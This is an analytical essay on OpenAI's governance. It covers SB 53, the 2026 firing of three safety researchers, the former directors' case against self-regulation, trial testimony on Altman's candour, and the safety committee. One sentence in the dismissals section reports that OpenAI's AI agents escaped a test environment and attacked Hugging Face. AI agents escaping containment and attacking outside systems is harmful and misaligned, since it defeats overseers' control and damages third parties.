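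SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addressed part of the problem the signatories had described. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people within the company, but not disclosures to journalists or independent safety groups.

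### The dismissals of autumn 2026

A new dispute over contact with outside safety groups arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

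OpenAI said the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It later alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR.

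On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI had been developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, by their account, failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to set clear rules for contact with safety groups, because their dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak.

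OpenAI defended firing the researchers the next day, citing "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). TMTPost's *因违反敏感信息政策，OpenAI称已解雇三名研究人员* adds that OpenAI had found problems beyond those the researchers described. The company denied punishing them for dissent or raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators.

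Critics were unconvinced. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had promised to work with an independent evaluator. But that promise does not entitle each employee to decide what to share, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the three dismissed employees broke clear rules or did their jobs under rules that later changed.

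The three researchers criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week of being dismissed, which the company's exit contracts of early 2024 would have forbidden. The new dispute was about what employees could safely do while they still worked there. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

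## Why did two former directors say OpenAI could not govern itself?

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that OpenAI had been better placed to govern itself than any other AI company and had still failed, so governments had to regulate the industry. *The Economist* published their article on 26 May, two days before OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, disputed their account on 30 May. Much of the evidence for judging between the two accounts came out only in May 2026, when former directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI.

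### The argument

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both hoped at first that the company's structure could be a model for others. By 2024 they had changed their minds, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the directors had to uphold its mission.
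2. It did not work. The directors used their main power, which was to dismiss the chief executive, but he was back within days and most of them had to leave.
3. Self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and other AI companies face the same incentives.
4. Governments therefore have to regulate AI companies.

Toner and McCauley also blamed Altman personally. DiBenedetto's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency* quotes their charge that his long-standing behaviour "undermined the board’s oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". The two former directors wrote that several senior leaders had privately accused him of cultivating a "toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that amounted to psychological abuse. These accusations were second-hand, and readers in 2024 could not check them.

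The former directors mentioned the recent resignations only briefly. They thought the "departure of senior safety-focused talent" and Altman's return to the board were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment. They had left the board six months earlier, so they were presumably judging these events from outside.

### Does one company's failure count against the others?

Toner and McCauley's inference about the whole industry is stronger than most drawn from one example, because they chose the example most favourable to self-governance. If directors with a legal duty to humanity could not resist commercial pressure, directors who answer to shareholders are unlikely to do better. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* a week after Altman's return.

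It is less certain that OpenAI was the best case. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes an alternative at Anthropic, where a Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the company. Its members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their power is supposed to grow until they can determine the company's direction. The trust might fail too. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who doubts that either company's structure can control the profit motive. But OpenAI's failure shows only that its own design was inadequate. Anyone who prefers a different design needs to explain why staff and investors could not overturn decisions made under it, as they did at OpenAI.

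The old board also made mistakes that a better board could have avoided. It acted quickly, without warning the people whose support it needed or giving Altman a chance to respond. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. If the directors had prepared a case, they might have kept her and other executives on their side.

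Even so, the directors could use their power to dismiss Altman only if other people stayed. Most of the staff protested against the dismissal, according to *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Many of them were paid partly in profit units, which would have been worth little if OpenAI had collapsed. A better explanation from the board could have changed some minds, but these staff would still have had a financial reason to oppose the dismissal. So the board's handling made the reversal more likely, but OpenAI's structure had already left the board exposed to one.

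The charges against Altman are weak evidence for the directors' argument about profit, because a dishonest chief executive can mislead the board of any organisation, including a charity with no investors. Only the reversal of his dismissal supports a conclusion about other companies, because they also have investors and well-paid staff.

Toner and McCauley called for regulation but accepted that governments might not do better. They wrote that badly designed laws could burden small companies and hold back innovation, and they warned against rules that shield the first companies in a market from competition. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes their advice that policymakers "act independently of leading AI companies" when writing the rules.

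### Taylor and Summers' reply

Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept the claims about events at OpenAI. They relied on a review by WilmerHale, which they had commissioned after joining the board and had overseen as chairs of a special committee. Toner and McCauley had both given evidence to the review. According to Taylor and Summers, WilmerHale rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They also regretted that Toner kept returning to the subject.

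They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact, as Kachwala reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). This is weak evidence about how he had treated their predecessors, because he had just been reinstated after a dismissal over his candour and had strong reason to be open with the new directors.

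The two sides agreed on regulation, at least in general terms. Taylor and Summers wrote that AI needed effective regulation and that OpenAI had discussed it with governments. But Caputo notes that when California considered SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, OpenAI and other companies argued for regulating themselves or waiting for Congress.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI gave these main findings:

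- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal.
- The old board's public statement of 17 November 2023 accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
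- They acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale concluded that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman, which is different from concluding that they were wrong to do so. Taylor told reporters in March that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to the Daily Journal.

### Safety or candour?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers had answered a charge the old board had never made. The board had said Altman was "not consistently candid", not that it dismissed him over an immediate danger. Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale on safety but left out its finding about the breakdown in trust, which supported Toner.

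Marcus was largely right about November 2023. Taylor and Summers had some reason to discuss safety, because Toner and McCauley's article had mentioned safety protocols and the departure of safety staff. But the finding Taylor and Summers quoted did not rebut even those points. Toner had said in a podcast, which Marcus quotes, that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not tell whether the processes worked, and they could have been unable to oversee safety even if no particular product worried them.

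Toner also complained that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply makes the omission more understandable, because few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, but it does not contradict what Toner said.

Marcus went too far in inferring that Altman must have helped to cause the loss of trust just because OpenAI had not said that the old board imagined it. A short summary written by one side cannot support that conclusion. The testimony two years later was much better evidence.

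### What the witnesses said under oath

McCauley testified by video that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Her concerns about Altman included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as The Mendocino Voice reports. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

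Both women were defending a decision they had made, so the executives' testimony matters more. Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had spent about a year gathering evidence for it, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, but he said he did so to try to save the company, and he did not say that the memo was wrong.

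Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. Her testimony against him is more credible because she was not justifying his dismissal. Her position also shows that someone could accept much of the directors' complaint and still think they had chosen the wrong remedy.

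Murati's most important claim was that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). If she was right, candour and safety were largely the same issue, because a false statement could have let a model skip a safety check.

Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. Their hired expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's side would prove the allegation, so his testimony is not evidence that it is true.

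Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's account of ChatGPT, saying the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony should be treated with more caution. Sutskever and Murati had competing interests too, having left to start their own AI companies. Still, these witnesses agreed that Altman had not been reliably honest, even though they had different interests and described different incidents.

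KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named the four former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty, Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

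That could explain one or two of the incidents, but it is less likely to explain a year of complaints from Sutskever and a separate set from Murati, both of whom worked closely with Altman. The testimony is good evidence that the directors had reason to distrust what he told them.

It is less clear whether profit caused the failure. Sutskever and Murati both said they had feared the company's collapse, not lower returns. Altman gave more direct evidence of the board's weakness when he testified that he would return only if the old directors left and a new board came in that "would work with me". It is hard for a board to oversee a chief executive who can choose whether to accept its members, whatever his motives.

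Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist and OpenAI board member, testified for the defence that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He said about 200 people there worked on safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, after the events that Toner and McCauley described. Musk agreed in cross-examination that any for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, including his own, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* said that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

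### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI argued that he had known about its for-profit plans for much longer. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Because the case was decided on timing, the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or whether Altman had lied to the board. Toner and McCauley had raised a different question, and even a finding that OpenAI had broken its obligations to Musk would not have shown that every AI company needs outside regulation.

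### Did the committee meet the objection?

The committee's first members were all insiders, and some would be judging their own work. On the day of the announcement, Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman's role could attract scrutiny, given Jan Leike's recent criticism.

Toner and McCauley had argued that self-regulation was unenforceable without external oversight, and a committee of the company's own board was still self-regulation, whoever its members were. At best, it could give the directors better information and more independence from the chief executive. In May 2024 it was badly designed even for that, because the chief executive, whose candour Toner and McCauley had doubted, was a member.

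OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman and the staff members left the committee. Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone as the other members. OpenAI wrote that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would also approve a new safety framework and receive regular reports on models before and after release.

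The directors still depended on management for much of what they knew. OpenAI's leaders briefed them on safety tests and appointed the Safety Advisory Group. Caputo warned that the Preparedness team might find a risk, but the advisory group could disagree and recommend doing nothing. The group's members had no protection against removal, so they might hesitate to defy the chief executive. The board would then be relying on people he controlled for the information it needed to oversee him.

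Caputo proposed modeling the advisory group on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and cannot be dismissed without cause. OpenAI's board could confirm the group's members, protect them from removal and set aside money for their work. He accepted that this would slow decisions and that companies would still need outside regulation. His proposal addresses McCauley's complaint more directly than a new committee chair does, since an independent chair can still receive misleading reports. OpenAI did promise the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which would help if staff felt free to speak.

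State governments became more involved in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California recorded that the committee could require safety measures, up to stopping a model's release. This partly answered the objection that nobody could enforce OpenAI's promises, because the company had now made some of them to public officials, but the committee still had to decide when to use its power.

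Altman's dual role remained a difficulty. At the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the business it was supposed to oversee, and asked whether he could dismiss himself. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman replied. The nonprofit's other directors could presumably still remove him, but an earlier board's attempt to do so in 2023 had failed.

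In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk that people permanently lose control of AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptably small. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it substantially by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence with others.

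Christiano brought expertise the committee had needed, and he was willing to criticise the company in public. But he wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he did not offer his own appointment as a reason to trust OpenAI. He also wrote that reducing the risk enough would take coordination within and between countries. On that point he was close to Toner and McCauley.

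Two months later, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). If California proves this, the committee will have failed at the job OpenAI gave it, despite having an independent chair and the power to stop a release.
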